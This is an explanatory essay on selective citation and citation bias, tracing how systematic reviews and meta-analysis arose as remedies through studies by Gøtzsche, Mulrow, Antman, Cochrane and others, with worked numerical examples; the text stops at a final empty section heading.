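# Systematic review methods as a remedy for selective citation

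## What is selective citation, and how does a systematic review try to prevent it?

Selective citation is the practice of citing studies because of what they found and leaving out others that are equally relevant. An author who cites the four trials in which a drug worked, but not the five in which it didn't, misleads readers even if every sentence is true. When many authors do this, studies with favoured results are cited more than the rest, a measurable pattern that researchers call citation bias. Systematic reviews were developed partly to prevent selective citation. A systematic review answers a stated question by searching for, selecting and appraising studies under explicit rules. In a narrative review, which is an older and still common form, the author chooses studies without stating any rules for finding or selecting them. The problem of choosing which studies to cite now also arises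 when an AI system searches the literature and writes an answer with citations.

Selective citation can be unintentional. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop recalls giving talks on children's language problems that cited three twin studies, all of which pointed to a strong genetic component. For a year or two, she failed to mention another study, from 2005, that had very different findings, even though she had collaborated with the researchers behind it and knew the result well. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review. A rule about how to search for studies might have prevented this, though an appeal to honesty would not have.

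### Where the term stops

Publication bias arises before selective citation, when studies with favourable results are published more often than others. *Balancing the Positives and Negatives*, an analysis of leading medical journals, reports that 53% of completed trials are published and that trials with statistically positive results are 2.69 times as likely to be published as other trials. Because authors can't cite trials they can't find, even an impartial author's citations will reflect this skew.

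Misquotation, by contrast, means misreporting a study that one did cite, and a reference list can be one-sided even without such errors. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that had checked medical authors' statements against the sources they cited. About 16.9% of the statements were wrong in some respect, and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. In one minor error, a paper referred to 42 patients where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

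Authors also cite haphazardly. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) distinguishes bias, a systematic deviation, from noise, the random variation in what different authors cite. If ten authors each cite a different random third of the trials, each author's readers get a poor sample, but the citations as a whole don't systematically favor any result. To show bias, an investigator therefore has to show that the omissions depend on the trials' results, not just that a reference list is short.

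### How researchers measure it

Gøtzsche (1987), in *Reference bias in reports of drug trials*, tested for selective citation by comparing the trials that authors cited with those they could have cited. He studied double-blind trials (neither patient nor doctor knows who gets which drug) of anti-inflammatory drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, and classified each as positive or not positive for the drugs it compared. For each report, he then compared the share of positive trials in its reference list with the share among all the trials its authors could have known about, meaning those they cited plus any others at least two years old. Suppose a report on the drug ketoprofen cites three earlier ketoprofen trials, two of them positive, and leaves out two others that are at least two years old, neither positive. Two-thirds of the cited trials are positive, compared with two-fifths of the available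 trials, so the selection leans positive.

Gøtzsche could analyse the reference lists of 111 reports. Bias was impossible in 35 of them, because every available trial pointed the same way. Of the other 76 lists, 10 were neutral, 22 leaned negative and 44 leaned positive. If authors had chosen references without regard to results, the 66 leaning lists should have split about evenly. Instead, 44 of them, or 67%, leaned positive, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 78%. A confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data; if researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Here the whole interval lies above 50%, so chance is a poor explanation.

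The prestige of the cited journals did not explain the pattern either. A narrower analysis, restricted to trials with the same comparison drugs that the authors had used or cited, gave 30 positive lists and 19 negative, a difference that could well be due to chance. Gøtzsche attributes this to authors having fewer trials to choose from in this analysis, and the main data support his explanation. When eight or more trials were available, 23 lists were positive and 7 negative, but when three or fewer were available, 5 were positive and 4 negative.

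Gøtzsche ended by asking whether review articles had the same fault. His later essay, *Citation bias*, describes a 2005 study that applied much the same test to narrative reviews on protecting asthma patients from house dust mites. Of the 38 reviews that recommended physical measures such as mite barriers, 27 had a positive selection of trials, one had a negative selection and 10 had a neutral one.

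Other investigators count the citations that each study receives. Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Scientific citations favor positive results*, brought together 52 studies of citation bias from across the sciences, though their search missed Gøtzsche's. Articles with statistically significant results (results that chance alone would seldom produce) received 1.6 times as many citations as articles without them (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). Articles whose authors explicitly concluded that their hypothesis was supported received 2.7 times as many (2.0 to 3.7). The evidence was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences. The larger second figure suggests that citing authors respond more to a paper's stated conclusions than to its statistics, although the two estimates may not come from the same studies.

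Journals may explain part of the excess. One study in that pool, of 458 medical articles, found that significant results doubled the citations, but the association vanished after adjustment for the journals' impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. Gøtzsche argues that if significant results help a paper into a prominent journal, and prominence brings citations, then the journal is a step on the path from result to citation, and adjusting for it removes a real effect. That seems right for readers, who see the skewed sample either way, but the journal's role does weaken the inference from citation bias to the motives of the people citing. The skew also doesn't always favour supportive results. Reviews of pneumococcal vaccine were twice as likely to cite an unsupportive trial as a supportive one, perhaps only because the unsupportive trials were newer.

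A finer method is to list every citation that articles in a field could have made to one another and check which ones they made. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to 36 articles on whether indoor pools cause childhood asthma. Given their publication dates, those articles could have cited one another 570 times, and did so 191 times. Articles that affirmed the link received 115 citations and missed 161, while articles that denied it received 47 and missed 102. The odds of being cited (citations received divided by citations missed) were therefore 115/161 = 0.71 for the affirming articles and 47/102 = 0.46 for the denying ones. Dividing 0.71 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of about 1.55, where 1 would mean no difference.

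An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. The affirming articles received 42% of their possible citations and the denying articles 32%, so the affirming articles were only about 1.3 times as likely to receive one. The investigators' odds ratio, from a model that allows for several citations coming from the same article, was 1.8 (1.1 to 2.9), and the association did not hold in every analysis. The preference for citing one's own work was much clearer, since articles with an author in common had 5.2 times the odds of citing each other. The investigators use "selective citation" more broadly than the definition above, for any unrepresentative choice of sources, and keep "citation bias" for choice by result. In their terms, this field showed clear selective citation but only weak citation bias.

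All these methods are used to study how authors choose among earlier studies. In *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, Robinson and Goodman (2011) measured how many they cite. They took 1,523 trial reports from 227 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies statistically, and treated trials in the same meta-analysis as relevant to one another. The median report cited 21% of the trials that had preceded it by more than a year. Those trials held 24% of the earlier participants, so authors were not simply citing the largest trials. Of the 1,101 reports with five or more earlier trials to cite, 254 cited none and 257 cited one. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many earlier trials existed.

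Robinson and Goodman could not tell why the other trials went unmentioned, and their figures alone fit chance as well as they fit bias. But an author who cites two trials out of twenty can support almost any conclusion. Practice has since improved in one respect, which is that more trial reports cite systematic reviews. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, a study of 4,003 trial reports, found that the share citing at least one rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% from 2020 on. Avoiding selective citation in these reports therefore depends largely on how the reviews they cite choose their studies.

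### One question, taken through a systematic review

Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024), in *Starting a review*, define a systematic review as an attempt to collate all the empirical evidence that fits eligibility criteria set in advance, in order to answer a specific question. Their chapter opens the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of health care. An invented review of whether text-message reminders reduce missed dental appointments shows how the stages work.

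The reviewers first define the question precisely. In medicine they usually name a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. For example, they might ask whether adults with a booked appointment are more likely to attend if they get a text message the day before than if they get no reminder. Without this step, a reviewer who found that reminders did not improve attendance could decide afterwards that the question had been about punctuality.

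Next they write a protocol, the plan of the review, before they select any studies. It contains the eligibility criteria, which are the rules for deciding which studies count as evidence. Here, the criteria might admit only randomised trials, in any language and from any year. According to Cochrane (2024), fixing the criteria in advance is one of the features that distinguish a systematic review from a narrative one. It stops reviewers from looking at the results first and then finding reasons to exclude trials they dislike. The protection is partial because reviewers often know some of the evidence before they write the criteria. Lasserson and colleagues concede this, and for that reason they want people from outside the subject on the team.

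Then comes the search. A narrative reviewer may work from memory, a personal file of papers and the reference lists of other articles, and Gøtzsche's study showed what following reference lists can bring in. The dental reviewers instead run a recorded set of search terms through several databases, and look for unpublished trials too. Two quantities describe how well a search performs:

recall = relevant studies found ÷ all relevant studies that exist

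precision = relevant studies found ÷ all records found

Suppose five eligible trials exist, and the search returns 200 records, including four of the five. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/200, or 2%. Broader search terms might find the fifth trial but also return another thousand irrelevant records. Reviewers generally accept low precision to increase recall, because they can discard irrelevant records but can't consider a trial the search missed. In practice, nobody knows how many relevant studies exist, so reviewers can only estimate recall.

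Next, two people independently screen each record to decide whether the study meets the criteria. They then settle their disagreements and note why they rejected each study that came close. A single reader could drop a trial with inconvenient results on a pretext, or out of tiredness, and no one would know. Cochrane will not publish a review by one person.

The reviewers now extract the same data items from every trial. One trial may report attendance after one month and after six, for all patients and for new patients only. The protocol specifies in advance which figure to use, to keep reviewers from choosing whichever looks best. From each trial, the reviewers want an effect size, which measures the size of the difference between the groups. Here it is the odds ratio for missing an appointment, so values below 1 favour the reminders.

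Reviewers appraise each trial by judging its risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting distort the result. People find flaws most easily in studies whose results they dislike, so the reviewers choose their questions beforehand and ask the same ones about every trial.

Synthesis brings the results together, in this case by meta-analysis. As Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain, most methods are variations on a weighted average. The commonest simple version weights each study by the inverse of its variance, that is, by 1 over the square of its standard error. The standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move the estimate; it is small in large trials, so large trials count for more. If Y is the effect in each study and SE its standard error, then

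pooled effect = sum of (Y × 1/SE²) ÷ sum of (1/SE²)

For odds ratios the calculation uses natural logarithms, and the analyst converts the answer back at the end. The four invented trials look like this:

| Trial | Odds ratio | Logarithm (Y) | Standard error | Weight (1/SE²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| B | 0.45 | −0.8 | 0.50 | 4 |
| C | 0.82 | −0.2 | 0.25 | 16 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 25 |

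The products of effect and weight add up to −10.4 and the weights to 49, so the pooled logarithm is −0.21 and the pooled odds ratio 0.81. The standard error of the pooled logarithm is 1 over the square root of 49, or 0.14. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.61 to 1.07. Reminders may help a little, and the trials are also compatible with no effect. An author who cited only trials A and B, and averaged them by exactly the same formula, would get an odds ratio of 0.41 with an interval of 0.20 to 0.81, and would announce that reminders more than halve the odds of a missed appointment. The arithmetic is faultless in both cases. (This version of the formula is simplest to interpret when all the trials estimate one and the same effect; a random-effects analysis allows the true effect to differ from trial to trial.)

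Finally, the reviewers write a report that lists the search terms, the number of records at each step, the studies that narrowly missed inclusion and why they were rejected, and any departure from the protocol. Because a reader can repeat the search or dispute an exclusion, an author can no longer leave something out silently. The search never found the fifth dental trial, so the report doesn't mention it, but a reader who knows of the trial can see that it is missing.

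## Why did expert reviews lose their authority?

For most of the twentieth century, a doctor who wanted to know whether a treatment worked would read an expert's review and trust it. Edward Huth, who edited the *Annals of Internal Medicine* from 1971 to 1990, recalls in *The move toward setting scientific standards for the content of medical review articles* (2008) that journal editors also saw no need to ask experts about their methods. A neurologist once sent the *Annals* a review on blood flow in the brain. The editor at the time consulted an eminent specialist, who had never heard of the author and so advised him not to bother with it. The journal rejected the review, but a more eminent journal published it and other authors cited it widely.

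### Reviewing as a kind of research

The first serious challenge to expert reviews came from American social scientists, who had too many studies to judge by reputation. *A Brief History of Research Synthesis* (Chalmers, Hedges and Cooper, 2002) reports that by the mid-1970s reviewers faced 833 tests of whether psychotherapy works and 725 estimates of how class size affects achievement. A reviewer who picks informally from that many results can support almost any view.

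In 1971 Richard Light and Paul Smith argued that researchers can test some hypotheses only by comparing related studies. For example, if small classes help young children but not teenagers, and each study covers a single age group, no single study will show the difference. Light and Smith did not expect the usual undisciplined review to show it either. Five years later Gene Glass coined the term "meta-analysis". The statistician Karl Pearson had already used the technique in 1904, when he averaged results on typhoid vaccine. After Glass named it, the method gained followers, but the psychologist Hans Eysenck called it "mega-silliness".

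Much of that quarrel was about the arithmetic. Iain Chalmers and his co-authors distinguish two problems that the quarrel had confused, the precision of an estimate and the choice of studies behind it. Pooling improves only the precision, and methods for choosing studies developed later. In 1980 Gregg Jackson examined 36 reviews from prestigious social science journals and concluded that their authors had given little thought to method. Light and David Pillemer's textbook, *Summing Up* (1984), ends with ten questions that a reviewer should answer for the reader, including how the reviewer selected the studies.

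### Fifty reviews in four medical journals

Cynthia Mulrow, a junior faculty member at the University of Texas, read that book. She had heard experts give dogmatic overviews of their subjects in hospital lectures, and she suspected that some of what they said was opinion. She used Light and Pillemer's questions to develop eight criteria. In *The medical review article* (Mulrow, 1987), she applied them to 50 reviews published in four major medical journals between June 1985 and June 1986. Seventeen reviews met three criteria, 32 met four or five, and one met six.

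Of the 50 authors, 40 stated a clear purpose and 37 stated clear conclusions, but only one clearly explained how he or she had identified, selected and validated the information. Readers could therefore almost never tell how an author had reached the conclusions. Huth at first rejected Mulrow's paper. He can't remember why, but he admits that he probably shared other editors' faith in experts. When he did publish it, he added an editorial saying that editors must share the blame.

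Mulrow judged only what the authors had reported. An expert might have searched thoroughly without saying so, and many of the other 49 reviews may have reached the right conclusion, but her survey established that readers had no way to tell.

Andy Oxman was working on the same problem at McMaster University in Canada, supervised by Gordon Guyatt. As a general practitioner in a remote community, Oxman had settled controversial questions by the prestige of the author, the institution or the journal. This often failed because prestigious people disagreed with each other, and he saw no reason to think they were less biased than anyone else. *Medicine's methodological debt to the social sciences* (Oxman and Guyatt, 2014) describes a survey in which the two asked medical editors how they judged reviews. Most relied on experts. One explained that his committee chose qualified authors and so monitored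 the quality of manuscripts "before they are even written". Only one editor insisted that authors use scientific methods and spell them out, and he said his journal published very few reviews as a result.

*Guidelines for reading literature reviews* (Oxman and Guyatt, 1988) told clinicians to check how a review defined its question, how widely its authors searched, and how they chose, assessed and combined the studies. *The Science of Reviewing Research* (Oxman and Guyatt, 1993) discussed the shortcomings of experts. *How to read a paper* (Greenhalgh, 1997) criticised them more strongly, saying that experts, who know what the answer "ought" to be, review their own subject less objectively than non-experts do.

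The meaning of "less objectively" depends on how the reviews are rated. If a rating scale rewards stated methods, an expert who writes from memory will score badly even when the conclusions are sound. A systematic method also doesn't neutralise strong opinions. In *The influence of the team in conducting a systematic review* (2017), Uttley and Montgomery cite a warning that clinicians find it particularly hard to acknowledge the harms of their own treatments, and they apply it to systematic reviews. Oxman himself still saw value in experts' experience. In *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (2019), he, Holger Schünemann and Yuqing Zhang say that a surgeon's statement "I operated on 100 patients and none died of prostate cancer" is evidence, though weak evidence. "Surgery works" is an opinion, and others can't assess it until they know what it is based on.

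### Vitamin C and the common cold

The dispute over vitamin C shows that choosing different studies can change the answer, which the evidence so far does not show. The dispute doesn't reflect well on either side, though.

In 1970 the chemist Linus Pauling, winner of two Nobel prizes, published a book recommending large doses of vitamin C against colds. The next year he backed it with two of the first meta-analyses in medicine, which Hemilä (2012) describes in *Meta-analyses on vitamin C and the common cold*. For the first, Pauling took four placebo-controlled trials and combined their P-values. A P-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. Pauling's method, devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, takes the P-values from k trials and calculates

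X = −2 × (ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln Pₖ)

If the treatment has no effect in any trial, X follows the chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, from which the analyst reads a combined P-value. Two trials that each have a P-value of 0.05 combine to give 0.017. Adding a third trial with a P-value of 0.5 raises the combined figure to 0.038. Leaving out a null trial therefore makes the evidence look stronger, and even a complete set of P-values doesn't measure the size of the benefit. Pauling obtained combined P-values of 0.0014 for the number of colds and 0.000022 for the total illness they caused.

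Thomas Chalmers (1975), in *Effects of Ascorbic Acid on the Common Cold*, reached the opposite conclusion. (This is the American physician, not Iain Chalmers.) He reviewed 14 trials and pooled the eight he considered well enough run. In those eight, people taking vitamin C had 0.09 fewer colds a year than those taking a placebo (standard error 0.06), and their colds were 0.11 days shorter (standard error 0.24). Neither difference was statistically significant. In the five trials he classed as poorly controlled, colds were 2.1 days shorter. He also objected that Pauling had averaged P-values instead of effects, and had omitted a second, entirely negative study by one of the investigators Pauling had chosen.

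One trial that Chalmers had helped run suggested why vitamin C might seem to work. Many volunteers had tasted their capsules and correctly guessed what they were taking. Among those who hadn't guessed, colds lasted as long with vitamin C as with placebo.

Paul Knipschild, a Dutch epidemiologist, made Pauling a standard example of selective citation in 1994. According to Greenhalgh, Knipschild and his colleagues searched systematically for evidence for and against Pauling's claims about vitamin C. They found one or two trials that strongly suggested it could prevent colds, and far more that showed no benefit, which an ordinary reader of Pauling would not have known about.

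Counting the trials with and without a benefit is a poor way to weigh them. *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature VI. How to Use an Overview* (Oxman, Cook and Guyatt, 1994) warns doctors against this "vote counting", which gives small trials as much weight as large ones and tends to miss small but real effects. Harri Hemilä, a Finnish researcher, argued that vitamin C had such an effect. In all 21 trials that gave at least a gram a day, the people taking it had shorter or milder colds. If each trial were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 21 favouring vitamin C would be 1 in 2²¹, or about one in two million.

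In *Vitamin C supplementation and common cold symptoms*, Hemilä (1996) examined three of the most influential reviews that dismissed vitamin C and reported serious inaccuracies in all of them. According to *Vitamin C Can Shorten the Length of Stay in the ICU*, Chalmers's review extracted some data wrongly, selected studies inconsistently and made calculation errors. The American Medical Association relied entirely on that review in 1987 when it stated that there was no reliable evidence that large doses prevent or shorten colds.

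The same paper puts the benefit at 0.93 days instead of 0.11 when the errors are corrected and only trials of at least a gram a day are included. Some of the increase comes from the new minimum dose, which the critics chose when they already knew the results. There may be good pharmacological reasons for that minimum, but it is still a choice about which trials count. Chalmers's choices are no easier to defend. He didn't say how he had found his 14 trials, so his review would have failed the same test that nearly all of Mulrow's fifty reviews failed. He also took an unweighted average, in which the smallest trial counts as much as the largest.

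Later evidence partly supports both sides. Hemilä (1998) accepted that large doses do not reduce the number of colds in ordinary people in Western countries. The Cochrane review, which he co-wrote, included placebo-controlled trials of at least 200 mg a day, and by 2005 it covered 55 comparative studies (Douglas and Hemilä, 2005, *Vitamin C for Preventing and Treating the Common Cold*). The 2013 version estimated that taking the vitamin regularly shortened colds by 7.7% in adults and 14.2% in children, according to *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine*. For an adult with a seven-day cold, that is about half a day.

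Chalmers's own figures could not rule out a benefit of that size, because his standard error of 0.24 gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 days longer to 0.58 days shorter. Pauling was wrong that ordinary people would catch fewer colds but at least partly right that their colds would be shorter. Many of his critics treated an imprecise estimate as proof of no effect. Each side still accuses the other of selecting evidence. *Are the UK's vitamin C recommendations evidence-based?* (2026) lists 18 placebo-controlled trials published before 1991 that the 1991 British recommendations did not mention. A leading member of the group behind those recommendations had suggested that one of the meta-analyses favouring the vitamin suffered from selection bias.

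### Adding the trials one at a time

The critics of expert reviews produced their most influential evidence on the treatment of heart attacks, where a wrong answer is more serious than it is for colds and could kill patients. They used cumulative meta-analysis, which shows when there was first enough evidence to answer a question.

The analyst puts the trials in order of publication and calculates the result of the first. When the second appears, the analyst pools the two, and repeats the calculation each time another trial reports. Suppose the four invented trials of text-message reminders came out in the order A, B, C, D. With the same weights as before, the running result would be:

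| Latest trial | Total weight | Pooled odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.98 |
| B | 8 | 0.41 | 0.20 to 0.81 |
| C | 24 | 0.65 | 0.43 to 0.97 |
| D | 49 | 0.81 | 0.61 to 1.07 |

The interval narrows on the logarithmic scale as the weight accumulates. In this example, the benefit is statistically significant in three consecutive analyses and then loses significance. Repeated testing makes false positives more likely. If a treatment does nothing, five equally spaced tests at the usual 5% level will produce at least one false positive about 14% of the time. The first significant result in a cumulative analysis is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

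Joseph Lau and colleagues applied the method in 1992 to streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks. By 1973, the pooled results of eight trials with 2,432 patients showed a statistically significant reduction in deaths. Researchers nevertheless ran 25 more trials with another 34,542 patients, many of them in comparison groups that did not get the drug.

Some of those later trials were worth running. The first eight trials averaged about 300 patients each and the next 25 about 1,400, and a cautious doctor in 1973 could reasonably have wanted a larger trial. But planning trial after trial without combining the results of the earlier ones is harder to justify.

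### What the textbooks advised

Lau also worked with Elliott Antman, Thomas Chalmers and others on a companion study, which compared running totals of this kind with the expert advice of the time. They went through 30 years of textbook chapters and review articles on heart attacks and recorded what each one recommended. Drummond Rennie, who handled the paper at the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and Iain Chalmers recount its findings in *Exposing the dangers to patients of medical reviews and textbooks that ignore scientific principles* (2009).

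Most experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for limited uses, until 13 years after pooled trials could have shown that the drugs worked. Seven years after the trials had established a reduction in deaths of about 20% (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.90), 14 reviews still omitted the treatment or called it experimental. Most experts did not recommend antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for routine use until 1986, ten years after a cumulative analysis could have shown the benefit.

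The pooled trials showed that one class of drugs for irregular heartbeat increased deaths. Iain Chalmers and his co-authors note that experts went on promoting some forms of care long after trials had shown them to be harmful. Reluctance to adopt new treatments would explain the late recommendations, but not the continued promotion of harmful care.

The 13-year delay is the best-known figure, and also the one most open to the charge of hindsight. Nobody in 1973 could look up a cumulative meta-analysis of streptokinase, and Glass had not yet coined the term "meta-analysis". Antman and his colleagues compared the experts with a reader who had every trial and a method that hardly anyone used. They also counted the delay from the first convincing pooled result. Repeated testing raises the risk that such a result is a false alarm, although later trials confirmed this one. The antiplatelet delay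 is harder to excuse, because a meta-analysis of those trials came out in 1980 and most experts still took another six years.

Heart attack treatment is also only one field, with an unusually large number of randomised trials. Where there are only three small trials, pooling them may tell a reader no more than a good expert would. Antman's group compared experts' advice with the evidence but did not examine reference lists the way Gøtzsche had, so they can't say whether the experts had cited selectively. Some experts may have missed the trials or not believed them. The study does show that readers who trusted experts on treating heart attacks often got advice that contradicted published trials.

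### The Cochrane Collaboration

In 1979, the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane strongly criticised his profession for not having organised a critical summary of all the relevant randomised trials, specialty by specialty, and kept it up to date. The first large-scale attempt covered pregnancy and childbirth. It led to a two-volume book in 1989, which ran to 1,500 pages and drew on hundreds of systematic reviews.

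Calling a review a meta-analysis did not make it reliable. *Epidemiology and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* (Moher and colleagues, 2007) describes a 1987 study, done before reporting checklists were introduced, in which Henry Sacks and others checked 83 meta-analyses for 23 features. On average, the reports covered 7.7 of the features adequately, and only six of the 83 mentioned a protocol.

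The Cochrane Collaboration, named after Archie Cochrane, grew out of the childbirth project. A centre opened in Britain at the end of 1992, and an international network followed in 1993. The Collaboration promised to prepare, maintain and disseminate systematic reviews of the effects of treatments across all of health care, and many people volunteered to help. Oxman, Cook and Guyatt told doctors that stated inclusion criteria make selective citation less likely. They cited Gøtzsche's results and a similar bias towards positive studies in 22 reports of cholesterol-lowering trials.

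The new organisation also used Antman's findings. Iain Chalmers, one of its leading figures, told a House of Lords committee that the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* had still called the benefit of clot-dissolving drugs unproven in 1987, five years after a systematic review had shown that they saved lives. In February 1995 the *Sunday Times* led with the story and blamed out-of-date textbooks for hundreds of deaths. A commentary in the *Lancet* defended textbooks, but a textbook chapter cannot be updated until the next edition. The childbirth group had published its reviews electronically since 1988 so that it could revise them when new trials appeared, and Cochrane proposed to do the same for the rest of medicine.

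## Do systematic reviews mislead less than ordinary reviews?

Antman's group found that expert advice on heart attacks often contradicted the published trials, but that doesn't prove systematic reviews would have misled doctors less. To find out, an experimenter would randomly assign reviewers to write either a systematic or an ordinary review, give them the same question and library, and check their conclusions against the truth. Psychologists have come closest to this, although they gave their reviewers the studies instead of letting them search.

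### The same studies, summarised in two ways

Cooper and Rosenthal (1980), in *Statistical versus traditional procedures for summarizing research findings*, gave 41 graduate students and faculty members the same seven studies on whether men and women differ in how long they persist at a task. They randomly assigned participants to review the studies in the usual way or to combine the results statistically. Taken together, the studies showed a difference, but 73% of the traditional reviewers concluded that there was probably or definitely no support for a difference, compared with 32% of those who used statistics. Cook and Leviton, assessing meta-analysis, inferred that traditional reviews are probably more conservative.

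A careful reader can easily miss an effect like this. If seven small studies all lean the same way, each with a one-sided P-value of 0.15, none is statistically significant, and someone who reads them one by one sees seven failures. Fisher's method, which Pauling used on vitamin C, gives X = −2 × 7 × ln 0.15 = 26.6 with 14 degrees of freedom, and a combined P-value of about 0.02.

Cooper and Rosenthal gave every participant all seven studies, so they tested how people combine evidence, not how they choose it. In 2001 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Gary Wells came closer to testing selective citation. They varied how memorable the studies' titles were, and found that people who summarised the literature by general impression leaned towards the results with memorable titles. A meta-analytic procedure corrected this bias. A narrative reviewer who works from memory runs the same risk, though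 Bishop warns in *The psychology of experimental psychologists* that experiments on biased reasoning are often artificial. She would like to see research on which studies people remember when they summarise a real literature.

### Reviews of mites, fat and diet

The narrative reviews on house dust mites covered a real literature, but most of their reference lists favoured positive studies. A 1998 systematic review by Gøtzsche and his colleagues had found that neither physical nor chemical measures against mites helped patients with asthma. Its later version covers 55 randomised trials with 3,121 patients. The trial that the narrative reviews cited most had seven patients in each group. According to Gøtzsche, its claimed benefit was a mistake and did not concern a clinical outcome. Many of the reviews' recommendations relied on non-randomised studies, and the most cited of those had ten patients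 in each group.

Those lists all came from reviews that recommended physical measures, so we can't tell from them how more sceptical reviewers chose their trials. Gøtzsche's group also both made the accusation and wrote the systematic review used as the standard. But readers can see without trusting his group that a trial with 14 patients is a poor reason to sell mattress covers when dozens of other trials exist.

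Reviews of fat-controlled diets for people with heart disease show the same division more clearly, because they disagreed with each other. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* traced which randomised trials each review cited during the years of controversy. Reviews that judged the trials to support the diet overwhelmingly cited only supportive trials, leaving out the others rather than criticising them. The remaining reviews were much more balanced. The investigators think these citation habits explain the disagreement, although reviewers who already believed in the diet might have chosen trials to match.

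The most direct comparison of methods on a single question concerns diet and depression. Thomas-Odenthal, Molero and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of review method on the conclusions of clinical reviews*, collected 50 reviews and sorted their conclusions by strength, adapting the method that Antman's group had used on textbooks. The person who set up the categories did not know which kind of review each conclusion came from. "Diet and nutrition are central determinants of mental health" counted as strong, for example, while "may be associated" counted as weak. The conclusions in the abstracts were as follows:

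| Conclusion | Narrative reviews (24) | Systematic reviews without meta-analysis (12) | Meta-analyses (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Weak | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The odds of a stronger conclusion were 8.9 times as high for narrative reviews as for the other two kinds together, with a very wide 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 36.8. The ratio was 3.0 (0.95 to 9.6) for conclusions in the discussion sections. The evidence did not justify strong conclusions. The one systematic review restricted to randomised trials had found that about half the trials showed no effect, and a meta-analysis of such trials had found a small benefit that publication bias may have inflated.

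The narrative reviews drew on 45.6% fewer studies, which fits the idea that their authors chose studies selectively. Their authors were also more likely to have possible conflicts of interest, such as food industry funding or membership of a society that promotes nutritional psychiatry. Enthusiasts may prefer to write narrative reviews, in which case the fault lies with the reviewers rather than the method. Cautious conclusions also aren't necessarily accurate. A reviewer who always calls for more research will never overstate a benefit, but won't help anyone treat depression.

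These results seem to contradict Cooper and Rosenthal's, since narrative reviewers were too cautious in the experiment and too confident about diet. The most likely explanation is that the two comparisons involve different mistakes. People who see all the studies and judge them one at a time tend to miss small effects, while people who choose their own studies can find whatever effect they expect. A systematic review addresses the first mistake by pooling results and the second by searching systematically for studies, and there is no reason to expect that both will always change the conclusion in the same direction.

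### Did meta-analyses predict the large trials?

Caution and complete references are only indirect signs that a review is right. Farber and Chang, in *Discrepances Between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials*, summarise a more direct test that Jacques LeLorier and colleagues in Montreal tried in 1997. LeLorier's team took 12 large trials, each with at least 1,000 patients, that four leading medical journals had published between 1991 and 1994. They compared the trials' results on 40 outcomes with those of 19 earlier meta-analyses on the same topics. The meta-analyses failed to predict the trial's result 35% of the time.

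That figure, which critics of meta-analysis have quoted ever since, depends on how LeLorier's group defined a failure. In every disagreement, one method found a statistically significant effect and the other did not. Suppose a meta-analysis gives an odds ratio of 0.80 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.98, and the large trial gives 0.82 with an interval of 0.67 to 1.01. The two estimates are almost identical, but the pair counts as a disagreement because one interval just includes 1. When LeLorier's group compared the sizes of the effects instead, they found a statistically significant difference in only 5 of the 40 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about two.

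Even perfect meta-analyses would fail the significance test fairly often. Imagine that every treatment works, and that each meta-analysis and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a common target when researchers plan a trial. The chance that one detects it and the other misses it is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

So the two would disagree 32% of the time even if neither were biased. Not all real treatments work, and a 35% failure rate could also reflect some bias, but on its own it is weak evidence that meta-analyses mislead.

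The test also assumes that the large trial is right. A trial of 1,000 patients may still be too small to detect a modest reduction in deaths, and it may enrol different patients or use a different dose from the earlier trials. Leading journals may also prefer trials that overturn what people believed. More importantly, LeLorier's group did not check how well narrative reviews had predicted the same 12 trials, so a method that is wrong a third of the time could still be the best available.

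A newer comparison, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2024), avoids some of these problems. The researchers compared smaller trials with mega-trials, which had more than 10,000 participants, and looked at the sizes of the effects, not just their significance. For each question they pooled the smaller trials, pooled the mega-trials if there were several, and divided one odds ratio by the other, so that a ratio of 1 means perfect agreement. Across 82 mega-trials the results were broadly comparable. But smaller trials published before a mega-trial gave more favourable results than both the mega-trial and the smaller trials published after it.

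The last comparison is the most worrying for a reader, who can only consult the trials that exist at the time. If the smaller trials exaggerate the benefit, a reviewer who finds and pools them all will exaggerate it too. A narrative reviewer who picks the most impressive of the same trials will do no better. Kastrati and colleagues' work mainly suggests that people should expect an early pooled benefit to shrink.

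### Cochrane reviews and the rest

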